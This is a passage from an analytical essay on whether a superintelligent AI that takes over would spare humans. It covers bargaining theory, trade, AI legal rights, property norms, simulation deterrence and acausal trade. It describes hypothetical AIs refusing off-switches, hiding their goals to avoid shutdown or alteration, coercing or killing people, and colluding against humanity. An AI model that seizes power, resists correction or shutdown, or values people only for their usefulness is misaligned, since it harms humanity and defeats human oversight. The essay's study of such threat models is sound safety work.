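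Soares's argument fits this pattern with the roles reversed. The AI has already won, and the risk it faces is that the people it spares may become strong later. Fearon notes that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. Humans could offer to give up advanced chips and AI research, and an AI with sensors everywhere could check that they had. But humans could not check the AI's intentions, and by disarming they would lose whatever bargaining power they had left. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded small islands near Leningrad. Fearon says the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and this led to a war both sides had wanted to avoid.

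### AI and humanity as adversaries

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly the power of human states and goals that conflict with ours. He expects the usual safeguards against war to work badly between humans and these systems.

He thinks the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. Benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and researchers only partly understand how the systems reach their decisions. The systems may also weigh evidence differently from people. Humans might be badly overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could be an adversary at all, and people who are certain that humans would win see no reason to negotiate.

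Power would also shift quickly, and some of the most obvious concessions would shift it further. An AI would weaken its position by accepting an off-switch, as humans would by letting it improve itself, so each side would worry about what the other would demand next.

Goldstein adds that a war could be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies often stop at lines both recognise, such as a river, a national border or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when each side has something similar to lose. For example, a country spares its enemy's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in the middle of our cities. Goldstein proposes, among other things, measuring what AI systems can do more accurately, limiting how fast they improve, and giving them their own territory so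 that both sides have a border to respect.

His analysis covers only the period when the two sides are fairly well matched. He says strategic models of conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side has so little to lose. A reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a post introducing the paper, compares AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. An AI, unlike a hurricane, could understand an offer, but it would still need a reason to accept. Humans would need something to offer or threaten for as long as they wanted the deal to last.

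### Killing fewer people during a takeover

An AI that has not yet won has more reason both to kill people and to spare them. Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill people to carry out threats meant to make humans back down, or because it has no other reliable way to stop them from fighting back. Redwood Research expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would have more trouble securing victory by gentler means. Even failed attempts to win could kill many people. If there are many rogue AIs, at least one is more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic.

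However, Redwood suggests that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies during the transition. It might also need workers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI could doom itself by killing everyone before it had all the skills needed to keep its hardware running. It could try to persuade or coerce the people who have those skills, but it would need all the relevant people, across many countries, who would be much harder to win over than a small group it chose. AI Impacts acknowledges that this would deter only an AI with long-term goals, since one without them might not care about its own survival.

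These reasons protect people only while the AI needs them. It would no longer need workers if robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, or allies once its victory was secure. The delay could still save lives, because the AI would meanwhile become able to guard people with fewer resources. By the time it no longer needed them, it might be able to control them without killing them.

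### Several AIs and the people between them

Fearon's model fits a dispute between AIs of similar strength much better than one between a superintelligence and humans. Each AI has a real chance of losing a war and has a lot to lose, so both would prefer a wide range of deals to fighting.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might also be able to make credible commitments to each other that humans cannot. For example, they might inspect each other's code, or simulate the war and agree to accept the result. Or they might merge by building a single successor to replace them both. If one AI had a 60% chance of winning, and each would lose a tenth of the total resources by fighting, war would leave the first with 50% of the resources on average and the second with 30%. Both would do better with a successor that devoted 60% of the resources to the first AI's goals and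 40% to the second's.

The ability to commit can also cause a war. If two AIs have each bound themselves to refuse any share below 60%, they cannot reach a settlement.

Peace among AIs might not protect humans. A commenter on Soares's post points out that European colonial powers, and even members of the same expeditions, constantly fought each other and still conquered other peoples. The commenter expects competing AIs to work together against humans in the same way and settle their own differences afterwards. Another commenter says AIs could divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. A third doubts that AIs would find it any easier to cooperate with each other than with us. The colonial record only partly supports the first commenter's view, since some conquerors relied heavily on local allies. A human group with something to offer might likewise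 find an AI willing to side with it.

People would be much more likely to survive if at least one of the negotiating AIs wanted them to live. An AI with a tenth of the power and a strong preservation goal could easily compensate the others if they all delayed for a month. But its rivals could also exploit its concern by threatening to harm people unless it gave up more of its share. Redwood lists such threats among the few reasons an AI might actively want to hurt a powerless population, and warns that the results could be worse than death.

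Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they struggle to unite against humans. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which twenty people fail to overpower a man with six bullets because they cannot act together. But such different AIs might also be unable to make peace with each other, and people could die in a war between them.

### Coexistence in nature

Brennan-Marquez draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even an AI with goals unlike ours would probably not exterminate or subjugate us. Powerful agents with conflicting aims usually end up in one of three stable relationships:

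- **Cooperation.** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops.
- **Avoidance.** Humans and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer finds it easier to move away than to wage war on jellyfish. Criminal gangs and large companies also tend to look for new markets before they try to destroy each other, partly because a desperate opponent can do damage out of all proportion to its size.
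- **Indifference.** Humans pay almost no attention to plankton.

Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can kill, as it has with many rainforest species. The essay's main claim is that such disasters are a small share of the relationships in nature, and that greater intelligence gives us no reason to expect a larger share. An AI that could exterminate us more easily could also avoid us or cooperate with us more easily.

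The trouble with this claim is that a cleverer AI can remove people with less effort, but to avoid them it must still give up whatever land, energy or time they need. That may even be a greater sacrifice, because a cleverer AI could do more with the same resources. Humans lived with smallpox for thousands of years because they had no way to get rid of it. Once they could, they eradicated it, and by 1980 the virus survived only in laboratories. Jellyfish may be safe because they are much harder to eradicate than smallpox and much less harmful.

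Counting relationships between species is also a poor guide to the odds. Most of the peaceful ones involve species that barely meet and have nothing to fight over, and a count of living species leaves out those driven to extinction. Soares's argument also depends on people having just built a superintelligence, whereas jellyfish have never built anything that could threaten humanity.

The damage a weaker opponent can do is better evidence for restraint, but that evidence comes from conflicts in which both sides had roughly equal minds and the stronger one could not watch every enemy at once. It therefore applies mainly to the early period that Goldstein describes. Bees are a more promising comparison for a very large gap in power, because they are safe without being able to threaten us much. But their safety depends on our lacking a cheaper way to pollinate crops. Soares notes that the number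 of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car gave people a substitute. He thinks the horses no longer needed for work survive because some people enjoy having them around.

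## Would trade or law protect agents who are much weaker?

Horses worked for people, and people fed and sheltered them in return. This arrangement lasted for thousands of years, then ended for most horses within about half a century. Humans might fare better with a superintelligence because they can make contracts and own property. Trade could make living people worth more to an AI than the resources they use. Law could protect people even after their work lost its value, if AIs relied on the same law.

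### Hot dogs, buns and land

Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Economists call this comparative advantage and credit it to David Ricardo. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia offers Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs.

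| | Work without trade | Work with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 30 hot dogs (18 hours) and 30 buns (8 hours): 26 hours | 15 hot dogs (9 hours) and 60 buns (16 hours): 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 30 hot dogs (30 hours) and 30 buns (20 hours): 50 hours | 45 hot dogs: 45 hours |

Both countries get what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour while Sylvania saves five. The deal works because in the time each takes to make a bun, Freedonia could make 0.44 of a hot dog and Sylvania 0.67. Trading a bun for any amount of hot dog between those two figures leaves both better off. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both tasks, the figures would stay the same and it would still gain from trading, but the same deal would save it less than four seconds.

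The principle compares trade only with leaving each other alone, not with taking what the other side has. At the original speeds, even if Sylvania accepted 20 hot dogs for the 30 buns, the fewest it would take, Freedonia would save only four hours. If Freedonia could easily seize Sylvania's fields, and they would save it more than four hours, it would do better to seize them. Yudkowsky objects that the usual arithmetic assumes each side's labour will go on existing whatever the other side does.

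He adds that a weak seller needs a willing buyer who has no cheaper alternative. Even if Bernard Arnault would enjoy an Oreo more than he would miss $77, he would not pay you $77 for one when he could buy it for less elsewhere.

### What a worker has to be worth

Leaving aside any one-off effort of removing a person, an indifferent AI gains by keeping them alive only if a year of their work is worth more to it than the most it could get in that year from the food, energy and space they use. Comparative advantage does not guarantee this, only that some price exists at which both sides prefer trading to not trading. That price may be too low for the person to live on.

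Growing one person's food takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that converted 20% of that light would give an AI 2,000 watts of electricity. So the AI would gain from feeding a person only if that person were more useful to it than the machines it could run on 2,000 watts. Many people are easily that useful today, because no machine can do their jobs. They might not be to an AI that could build robots as skilled as they are.

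The ability to do useful work did not protect horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull as much as ever, but tractors and lorries did the same work for less, and farmers could grow other crops on the land used for feed, which had been roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter. The number has since recovered to several million, mostly horses kept for riding and racing.

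Humans are more adaptable than horses. When machines took over most farm work, farm labourers, unlike horses, found other jobs. But they could do so because people still did some valuable tasks better than machines.

### Would a superintelligence still hire people?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that human work could keep its value even after AIs surpass people at every task. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing it herself would mean giving up $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might offer people something, such as vaccine formulas, in return for maintaining its servers, so that it could use all its computing power to look for primes.

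Trade protects people only if they use little of the AI's scarcest resource. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. An AI short of computer chips might prefer to hire people, because they don't need chips to live. Salib and Goldstein add that a more powerful AI might escape an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips could become its main constraint.

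This seems plausible for a few years but doubtful for longer. Making chips takes materials and energy. An AI that could build more factories would keep doing so until energy, materials or space ran short, and people need all three. It could also give simple jobs, such as replacing parts in a server, to robots with cheap, outdated chips, which wouldn't take any computing power that the AI would rather use for primes. Like Arnault, the AI would compare the human seller with every other source of the same service.

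People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. We can't hire them because they cannot understand an offer and may not remember a promise for five minutes. But AIs will be able to talk to us, and people can keep agreements.

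Grace is right that the comparison with ants confuses being unable to communicate with having nothing to offer. But being able to communicate helps only those who have something to offer. Horses learned to follow spoken commands, and people still replaced them with machines. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us.

She also points out that even an unskilled creature can make a deal by agreeing to move out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. Such a promise is worth at most the effort it saves. The creature also needs somewhere to go, and an AI that wanted to use the whole planet might have nowhere to offer.

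### Rights that could make peace pay

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser saw cooperation as a convergent instrumental goal, since agents with almost any aim can achieve more with willing partners. If they are right, we should expect a superintelligence to tend to cooperate for the same reason we expect it to seek resources. But this gives it a reason to cooperate only with partners who add more than they use, so the argument does not protect people whose work is no longer worth the resources they use.

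Salib and Goldstein present the case for cooperation as a game. If humans and AIs attack each other, each side gets 1,000. If one attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If they leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than under peace. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), an interview podcast about AI safety, Salib suggests that the two sides could divide resources, for instance by giving the AIs Jupiter. But no court could enforce such a treaty after a successful betrayal.

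Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. Courts could then enforce millions of small exchanges, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than 5,000, which exceeds the payoff from a successful attack. Peace is still not guaranteed, because each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs legal rights would signal an intention to cooperate.

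The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges required, but with a constant discount rate, even an endless series of exchanges has a finite total value. That total exceeds 5,000 only if each exchange is worth at most 0.06% less than the one before. With one exchange a day, this allows a discount rate of up to about 20% a year, so a patient superintelligence would easily meet the condition.

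A more serious weakness is that the game stops after an attack, so the winner collects its 5,000 and produces nothing more. A superintelligence that had removed humanity would still have its factories and computers, and the land and energy people had been using. Suppose these gave it 4 in each later round. An AI that got 3 a round from cooperating would then never catch up. Peace is better for the AI in the long run only if people add more to its output than it could get from the resources they use, the same condition as before.

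Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to trade. They think an AI would have to be very powerful for this to apply, because it would need to defeat humans with trivial losses and without letting them destroy anything it wanted. But a superintelligence that already held effectively all power would come close to meeting this condition. They propose denying AIs any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, because a sudden increase in AI power could remove the incentive for peace.

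Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AIs without legal rights have reason to hide their real goals, since their owners could shut them down or alter them. With rights, they could state those goals openly and negotiate. Gradual progress would strengthen this argument. If AIs could get rich by lawful work long before any of them could seize power, many would own property that an upheaval might destroy, and humans would have time to work out compromises with them.

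However, gradual change would not remove the problem of shifting power. A compromise would last only if the AIs valued it for some reason that did not depend on human strength.

### Why the rich young do not rob the old

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) wrote in *Re: Thinking about the future*, a message to a mailing list, that if an AI turned violent, people would hunt it down and kill it, and perhaps its kin as well. That threat would deter an AI only if people were strong enough to carry it out.

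Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, gives an argument that could still apply if humans lost power. Someone choosing a country to retire in has few skills to sell, so they mostly need the people there to obey the law and respect property. Humans living among far more capable robots would be in a similar position. If the robots kept peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans, people could live comfortably on their savings.

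This protection requires many AIs. In an interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson argues that an AI surrounded by a million others would have to pursue its goals without provoking them. He describes large companies as a kind of superintelligence that can do far more than any individual but still operates within limits. He still expects artificial life to take over the Earth eventually, and his optimism is only about how that happens.

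Retired people in rich countries own a large share of the wealth and could not win a fight against the young, yet younger people do not get together to rob them. This is partly because many of the young love their parents and because old people vote, but neither reason would restrain an indifferent AI that had taken power. Workers also expect to grow old and want their own savings to be safe when they do, and a similar motive might restrain such an AI.

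Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, builds on this third reason in episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026). Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human work remaining useful, but Assadi's allows people to live entirely off what they own. He argues that the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution to share out Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars, because the residents of each state would then worry that theirs might be next. Similarly, an AI that expected newer models to make it obsolete would not want to establish a rule that the strong may take property from those who are no longer useful.

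He also cites Soviet Russia's seizure of land and factories after 1917, when industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. These figures are weak evidence for his argument because a civil war was also going on and the government was taking property from people who ran much of the economy. As Filan objects, robbing people who produce nothing would not reduce output in the same way.

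The argument therefore depends on whether AIs would see what happened to humans as a warning about themselves. Filan suggests that engineers could upgrade old AIs more easily than people, so AIs might never become obsolete as humans do. Assadi replies that people might be upgraded too, perhaps after a brain scan. Filan also points out that most people who worry about how AIs will treat weaker creatures still eat meat, though they could set a better example by stopping. Assadi answers that animals do not respect others' right to life, and that most people have never thought about the comparison.

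I would add that AIs have reason to fear being next only if more advanced AIs might follow them. Suppose AI design reached its limit and everyone knew it. The most advanced AIs would have no successors to fear, so they would lose this reason to respect weaker agents' property. The second most advanced would foresee this and gain little protection by sparing those below them, and the same reasoning would apply at each level down to humans. This would not happen if the AIs were unsure whether better ones were still to come.

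In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends another approach, in which older generations pay younger, stronger ones to preserve particular loyalties. This could work as long as the older generations controlled the money. One reader of the post doubts that property would survive such a large change.

### A rule that leaves out only humans

Even if AIs needed property rights among themselves, they might not extend those rights to humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody thinks of a farmer as a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Other AIs might likewise still trust an AI that took human property as a partner.

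They add that humans could not take part if AIs secured their agreements by inspecting each other's minds or building a joint successor. This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument because AIs could then adopt a rule that excludes humans without threatening older AIs. An AI that expected to become obsolete would fear a rule that allowed robbing anyone useless, but not one that protected only the property of agents whose minds could be inspected, since its own mind could still be inspected.

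Assadi argues that less capable agents can still take part in whatever forms of trade they understand. A man selling ice cream on the beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon does not take his stock. The example shows that a shared legal system can include very unequal members, but it doesn't show that the stronger members would choose to include the weaker ones. Governments stop Amazon from robbing people, and Amazon has little use for his stock.

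Property law has excluded a group of people without collapsing. For about two centuries, law in the American colonies and then the United States protected the property of free people while treating enslaved people as property. Slaveholders could borrow, invest and trade on a large scale, and the exclusion did not make other owners feel that their own property was at risk. Slavery ended after a civil war, in a country where many free people had come to think it was wrong, an objection that indifferent AIs would not have.

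Humans already own nearly everything, an advantage that hens and enslaved people lacked. If AIs joined the existing system gradually, they would hold shares in human companies and lend to human borrowers. Cancelling every human claim at once could then disrupt contracts among the AIs too, so some might prefer to keep the system.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an arrangement would last. They imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions, and predict that humans would end up in control, though nobody could say exactly how. Their comparison is most convincing for large holdings. AIs would gain much by taking most of the world's wealth from humans, and could perhaps do it legally through taxes or clever contracts. They would gain far less by taking the last small share, which could still be enough to keep everyone alive.

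### What happened to Native Americans

Both sides cite the European settlement of North America. Yudkowsky uses it to show that comparative advantage does not protect people when a stronger group values their land more than their labour. Europeans and Native Americans could both have gained from trade, but Europeans still took the land.

The history fits the survival condition well. Europeans in the fur trade depended on Native hunters, but settlers who came for farmland had much less use for the people living on it. Law did not protect the Cherokee, who had treaties with the United States and a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but six years later soldiers drove most of them out, and thousands died.

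Optimists point out that Native nations still have land, governments and rights that courts enforce, even though they could not win a war against the United States today. One reason for the government not to abolish these is that other minorities might then fear for their own rights. Another is that many Americans would think it wrong, but this reason depends on people caring about each other, which indifferent AIs would not do.

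This outcome offers some hope that members of a weaker group might survive, but much less hope that many would. By 1900 the Native population of the United States had fallen to about a quarter of a million, after centuries of disease, war and displacement. Today's protections came too late for most of those who needed them. This happened even though the settlers were not strictly indifferent. Some objected to the removals on moral grounds, and some married into Native families.

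### How long the protection could last

Several conditions could make trade or law protective, and each could end in a different way.

| What protects people | What would end the protection |
|---|---|
| Humans and AIs have comparable power | An AI becomes able to win a conflict at little cost |
| Human work is worth more than the resources people use | Machines do the same work with fewer resources |
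| Several AIs rely on a law that also covers humans | One AI defeats the others, they merge, or they agree on a law that leaves humans out |
| Human property is closely tied to AI property | AIs separate their own claims from human ones |

If AI industry grew quickly, humans would probably first lose power comparable to that of AIs, and their work could lose its value soon afterwards. If machines matched human output today and doubled theirs every year, people would produce less than 0.1% of the total after ten years. Their work might still be worth more than the resources they used, but an AI would lose very little by going without it.

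Shared law could last much longer because it depends on how AIs deal with each other and does not require humans to be useful or strong. It might protect people for centuries if AIs remained divided, could not easily verify each other's intentions and kept expecting better successors. But one decisive victory or a merger could end it within days. If a single superintelligence held effectively all power, no court or rival could enforce human rights against it. People it did not value would then be safe only while their work was worth more to it than the resources they used.

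## Could curiosity, simulation or distant civilisations give it a reason to spare them?

An AI that no longer needs human workers, and that no court or rival can restrain, might still gain something by leaving people alive. It might learn from them, suspect that someone is testing it, or expect a civilisation beyond its reach to reward it for sparing them. None of these reasons requires it to care about people. In the earlier notation, the weight *w* stays at zero, but what the AI would lose by removing people lowers *c*, its net gain from doing so. That gain is probably under a billionth of what a patient AI could eventually have, so even an unlikely benefit from sparing people might outweigh it.

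### Curiosity and the value of waiting

Elon Musk gave the best-known version of the curiosity argument in a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023. He said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

Chakrabarti (2025) develops the idea in *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AI systems that updates a 2023 letter by James Miller and three co-authors. Humans are a real example of an advanced species that evolved, so studying them might help an AI deal with other such species it meets. The AI will also know much more later, and might then find a use for people that it cannot yet foresee. If it had killed them, it would have to recreate them, which Chakrabarti thinks might take more resources than keeping them alive.

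The value of keeping this option open depends on how likely the AI is to find such a use, and how much more it would then gain from living people than from records of them. Suppose sparing people delays the AI by a month, and it loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe as a result. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a use for people, sparing them is worthwhile only if living people would then be worth at least one part in 60 million of the reachable universe to it.

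Good records would make that extra value very small. The AI could scan brains, sequence the DNA of every species and copy every archive before using the planet for something else. Recreating people later might also take far fewer resources than Chakrabarti suggests. If the AI could reach 10²¹ stars, a month's delay would lose it the equivalent of about 17 billion stars, whereas rebuilding one planet's living things from records would probably take far less than the resources of one.

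Records can omit details that later prove useful, however. The quagga, a kind of zebra, died out in 1883, and about a century later biologists recovered DNA from a museum skin that had been preserved before anyone knew what DNA does. An AI that did not know what it would later want to learn might therefore keep some originals as well as records. But the biologists needed only a skin, and an AI might be satisfied with tissue samples or a few thousand captives.

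Chakrabarti's partial answer is that a small sample of humans would not produce the same ideas and art as a civilisation of billions, because the few people who produce highly original work depend on that civilisation. This would matter to an AI that wanted new human culture, but the AI would still compare humanity with everything else it could create using the same resources. Musk may be right that a planet with people is more interesting than one without them, but a curious AI might be able to design something that interested it more than either.

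An AI might also treat the people it studies badly. Biologists find mice useful and interesting, but breed and kill them by the million. An AI curious about how people respond to hunger or isolation would have a reason to starve or isolate them. Curiosity is therefore a better reason to expect some humans to survive than to expect most to survive or the survivors to be free.

### A test the AI cannot rule out

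An AI that has just taken over may not be sure that its world is real. A more advanced civilisation might be running it in a computer simulation to see how it uses power, and might reward it for treating people well.

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed deterring a rogue AI by exploiting its uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom discussed the idea briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thought it might be simulated could hold back because of what it believed the simulators wanted, even if there were no simulators. Bostrom's earlier simulation argument gives it some reason to take the possibility seriously. If advanced civilisations run large numbers of simulations of worlds like ours, most minds that seem to be in our situation are simulated.

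Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability *q* that it is in a test that rewards sparing people. Let *r* be the reward, as a share of everything it could get if its world were real, and suppose that sparing people in the real world loses it a billionth of that total. If the AI values only real resources, it should spare people when:

*q* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × 10⁻⁹

| Chance of such a test | Reward for sparing people | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
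|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Spare |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 10 million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | Remove |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Spare |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 100,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ | Remove |

The probability can therefore be very small if the reward is large enough.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity settles much of the universe after building a superintelligence that shares its values, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. These simulations would test how an AI behaves after it takes over. To pass, the AI must prevent other dangerous AIs from being built, leave people otherwise unharmed, and alter itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before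 it becomes much more intelligent or starts investigating whether its world is real.

An AI that passes receives ten real planets, and one that fails gets at most a computer to run on. If the AI values every planet equally and would lose only one by sparing people, the offer is worth accepting when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If ten planets turned out to be too few, for example because the AI cared about delay, Matolcsi would run more simulations or offer a larger reward.

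He would give an AI less for treating humans worse. An AI would get two planets if it left only some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept scans of their brains running in a virtual world. He accepts that this would not prevent mass death during a takeover. The loss of a few planets would not deter an AI that could improve its chance of winning the universe by using nuclear weapons.

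### Would the testers want people spared?

Matolcsi wrote his proposal partly in reply to *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), in which Soares argues that a superintelligence could tell when it was in the real world. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run, so the AI could try to factor enormous numbers, or make clever trades and see whether the stock market responded like one with millions of real people in it.

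Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans could not fool a superintelligence. But a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could probably supply the right results for a young AI's experiments, and could even interfere with its senses or reasoning. This reply seems good for the first stage of a takeover. Later, as the AI spread across more of the universe, it would become increasingly confident that nobody was simulating all of it. The plan therefore works only if the AI has already made a promise it cannot undo, and Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI may find it hard to change its own goals reliably enough to do this.

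Soares also asks why the testers would reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. This is a serious problem because rewards for opposite conduct cancel out. In the first row of the table, suppose the AI also sees a 0.95 in 1,000 chance that other testers would give the same reward for removing people. The net chance in favour of sparing people is then 1 in 20,000. The expected gain from sparing them falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the expected loss, so the AI removes them.

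Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would have an especially good reason to simulate this moment in history. He hopes that an AI will read his post and treat it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such plans. A commenter objects that an AI that had won could also run simulations to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore humans. Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. An AI that values all planets equally would not give up several planets to gain one, but some humans would gladly do so to save everyone on Earth.

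This makes human testers a more likely source of rewards than corkscrew enthusiasts, though it does not establish how much more likely. Matolcsi also concedes that the AI might ignore the argument. Plenty of people who are shrewd about politics would never give up anything real just because they might be in a simulation.

Soares also objects that if the testers threatened to make simulated copies of the AI suffer for harming people, it would refuse to give in, because agents that yield to threats attract more of them. Matolcsi opposes such threats on moral grounds as well. He wants every simulated AI, including those that fail, to end up better off for having existed.

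### Decisions that someone else has predicted

Matolcsi sees his plan as acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other. In worlds where AI went well, humans would help achieve the goals of AIs from worlds where it went badly. In return, those AIs would spare the people in their own worlds. The humans would not need to simulate whole worlds if they could predict in another way which AIs would keep the bargain.

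Whether an AI would take part depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions. Philosophers often compare such rules using Newcomb's problem, in which you can take box A alone or both boxes A and B. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes.

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause. It takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is in them. Soares prefers logical decision theory, which treats the choice as the result of a reasoning process that the predictor has already modelled. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, an agent that follows this theory expects *p* × $1,000,000 from taking only box A and (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking both. It therefore takes only box A if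 the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A causal decision theorist would ignore a benefactor in another world, since its actions could not affect whether the benefactor rewarded it. It might still respond to the possibility that it is in a simulation, because its behaviour there would cause the reward. Redwood Research suggests that simulations could be a way to trade with AIs that are naive about decision theory. We also can't assume that competition would leave only AIs open to acausal trade. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that an agent can correctly follow a decision theory that supports acausal trade without ending up with more resources than its rivals.

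An AI that used logical decision theory would not be generous either. Soares stresses that it would cooperate only if the other side's behaviour depended on its own, so he doubts that it would repay the people who built it. It would gain by repaying them only if they would not have released an AI that was going to betray them. People who cannot tell whether an AI will betray them would release it either way, so it loses nothing by betraying them.

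Sparing people would be a way for the AI to repay its makers. If this took a billionth of its resources, it would be worthwhile as long as the AI saw more than about a one-in-a-billion chance that its makers could tell whether it would repay them. Ruling out that chance takes about as much evidence as correctly predicting 30 coin tosses in a row. Soares thinks a superintelligence could study human minds closely enough to get the equivalent of 75 tosses.

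### What a successful civilisation could afford

Distant benefactors might be better partners, but only if enough of them exist. They could, for example, be in other branches of a quantum multiverse. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so humanity might succeed with AI in some branches and fail in others.

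Suppose a fraction *p* of similar civilisations succeed, and the AI in each of the others would give up a billionth of its universe by sparing people. There are (1 − *p*)/*p* failures for each success, so each successful civilisation must give the AIs more than 10⁻⁹ × (1 − *p*)/*p* of its own universe for the trade to be worthwhile for all of them.

| Share of civilisations that succeed | Share of its universe that each must pay |
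|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 parts in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 part in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | About 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | Almost everything |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) | About 40 trillion times everything it has |

The last row uses a figure from Soares. In comments on both posts, he warns against confusing our uncertainty about the future with the share of branches that succeed. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may really think there is an 80% chance that almost every branch fails. If so, an AI that has won should expect very few benefactors. Soares chose 2⁷⁵ as roughly the point at which survivors could not buy even one star for each failed branch if they spent everything they had, not as an estimate of how rare success is.

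Matolcsi replies that the benefactors need not have separated from us recently. A branch that split off 200 years ago, or another civilisation much like ours, could make the same offer. Soares agrees that success is much more common among branches that split off earlier, because small random events decades ago would have changed who was born. He adds that these more distant benefactors would have many more doomed populations to help and less reason to care about us in particular. The table already accounts for the number of failures, but only if the benefactors are willing to use resources to help strangers.

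The benefactors would also have to offer what the AI wants, and one AI might want paperclips while another wants gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggests simulating how such AIs arise and rewarding each kind in proportion to how often it appears. Soares initially argued that the benefactors would waste nearly all their rewards on imaginary AIs because they could not tell which ones had really existed. He withdrew this objection after he and Matolcsi discussed it privately while preparing a bet on who was right.

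### Would the survivors want to pay?

Soares doubts that kind civilisations would spend their resources this way, because they could create more happy lives in worlds with friendly AIs, where they would not have to compensate an AI for leaving people alone. Matolcsi accepts that total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would reject the deal for this reason, since they would not give up ten planets in one world to save one in another.

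Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. People with such preferences lose little by giving up a few planets when they have billions, and might give up much more to save a world that would otherwise have no people left. A small minority could provide everything needed to save it if a successful civilisation let its members use their own shares of its resources as they liked.

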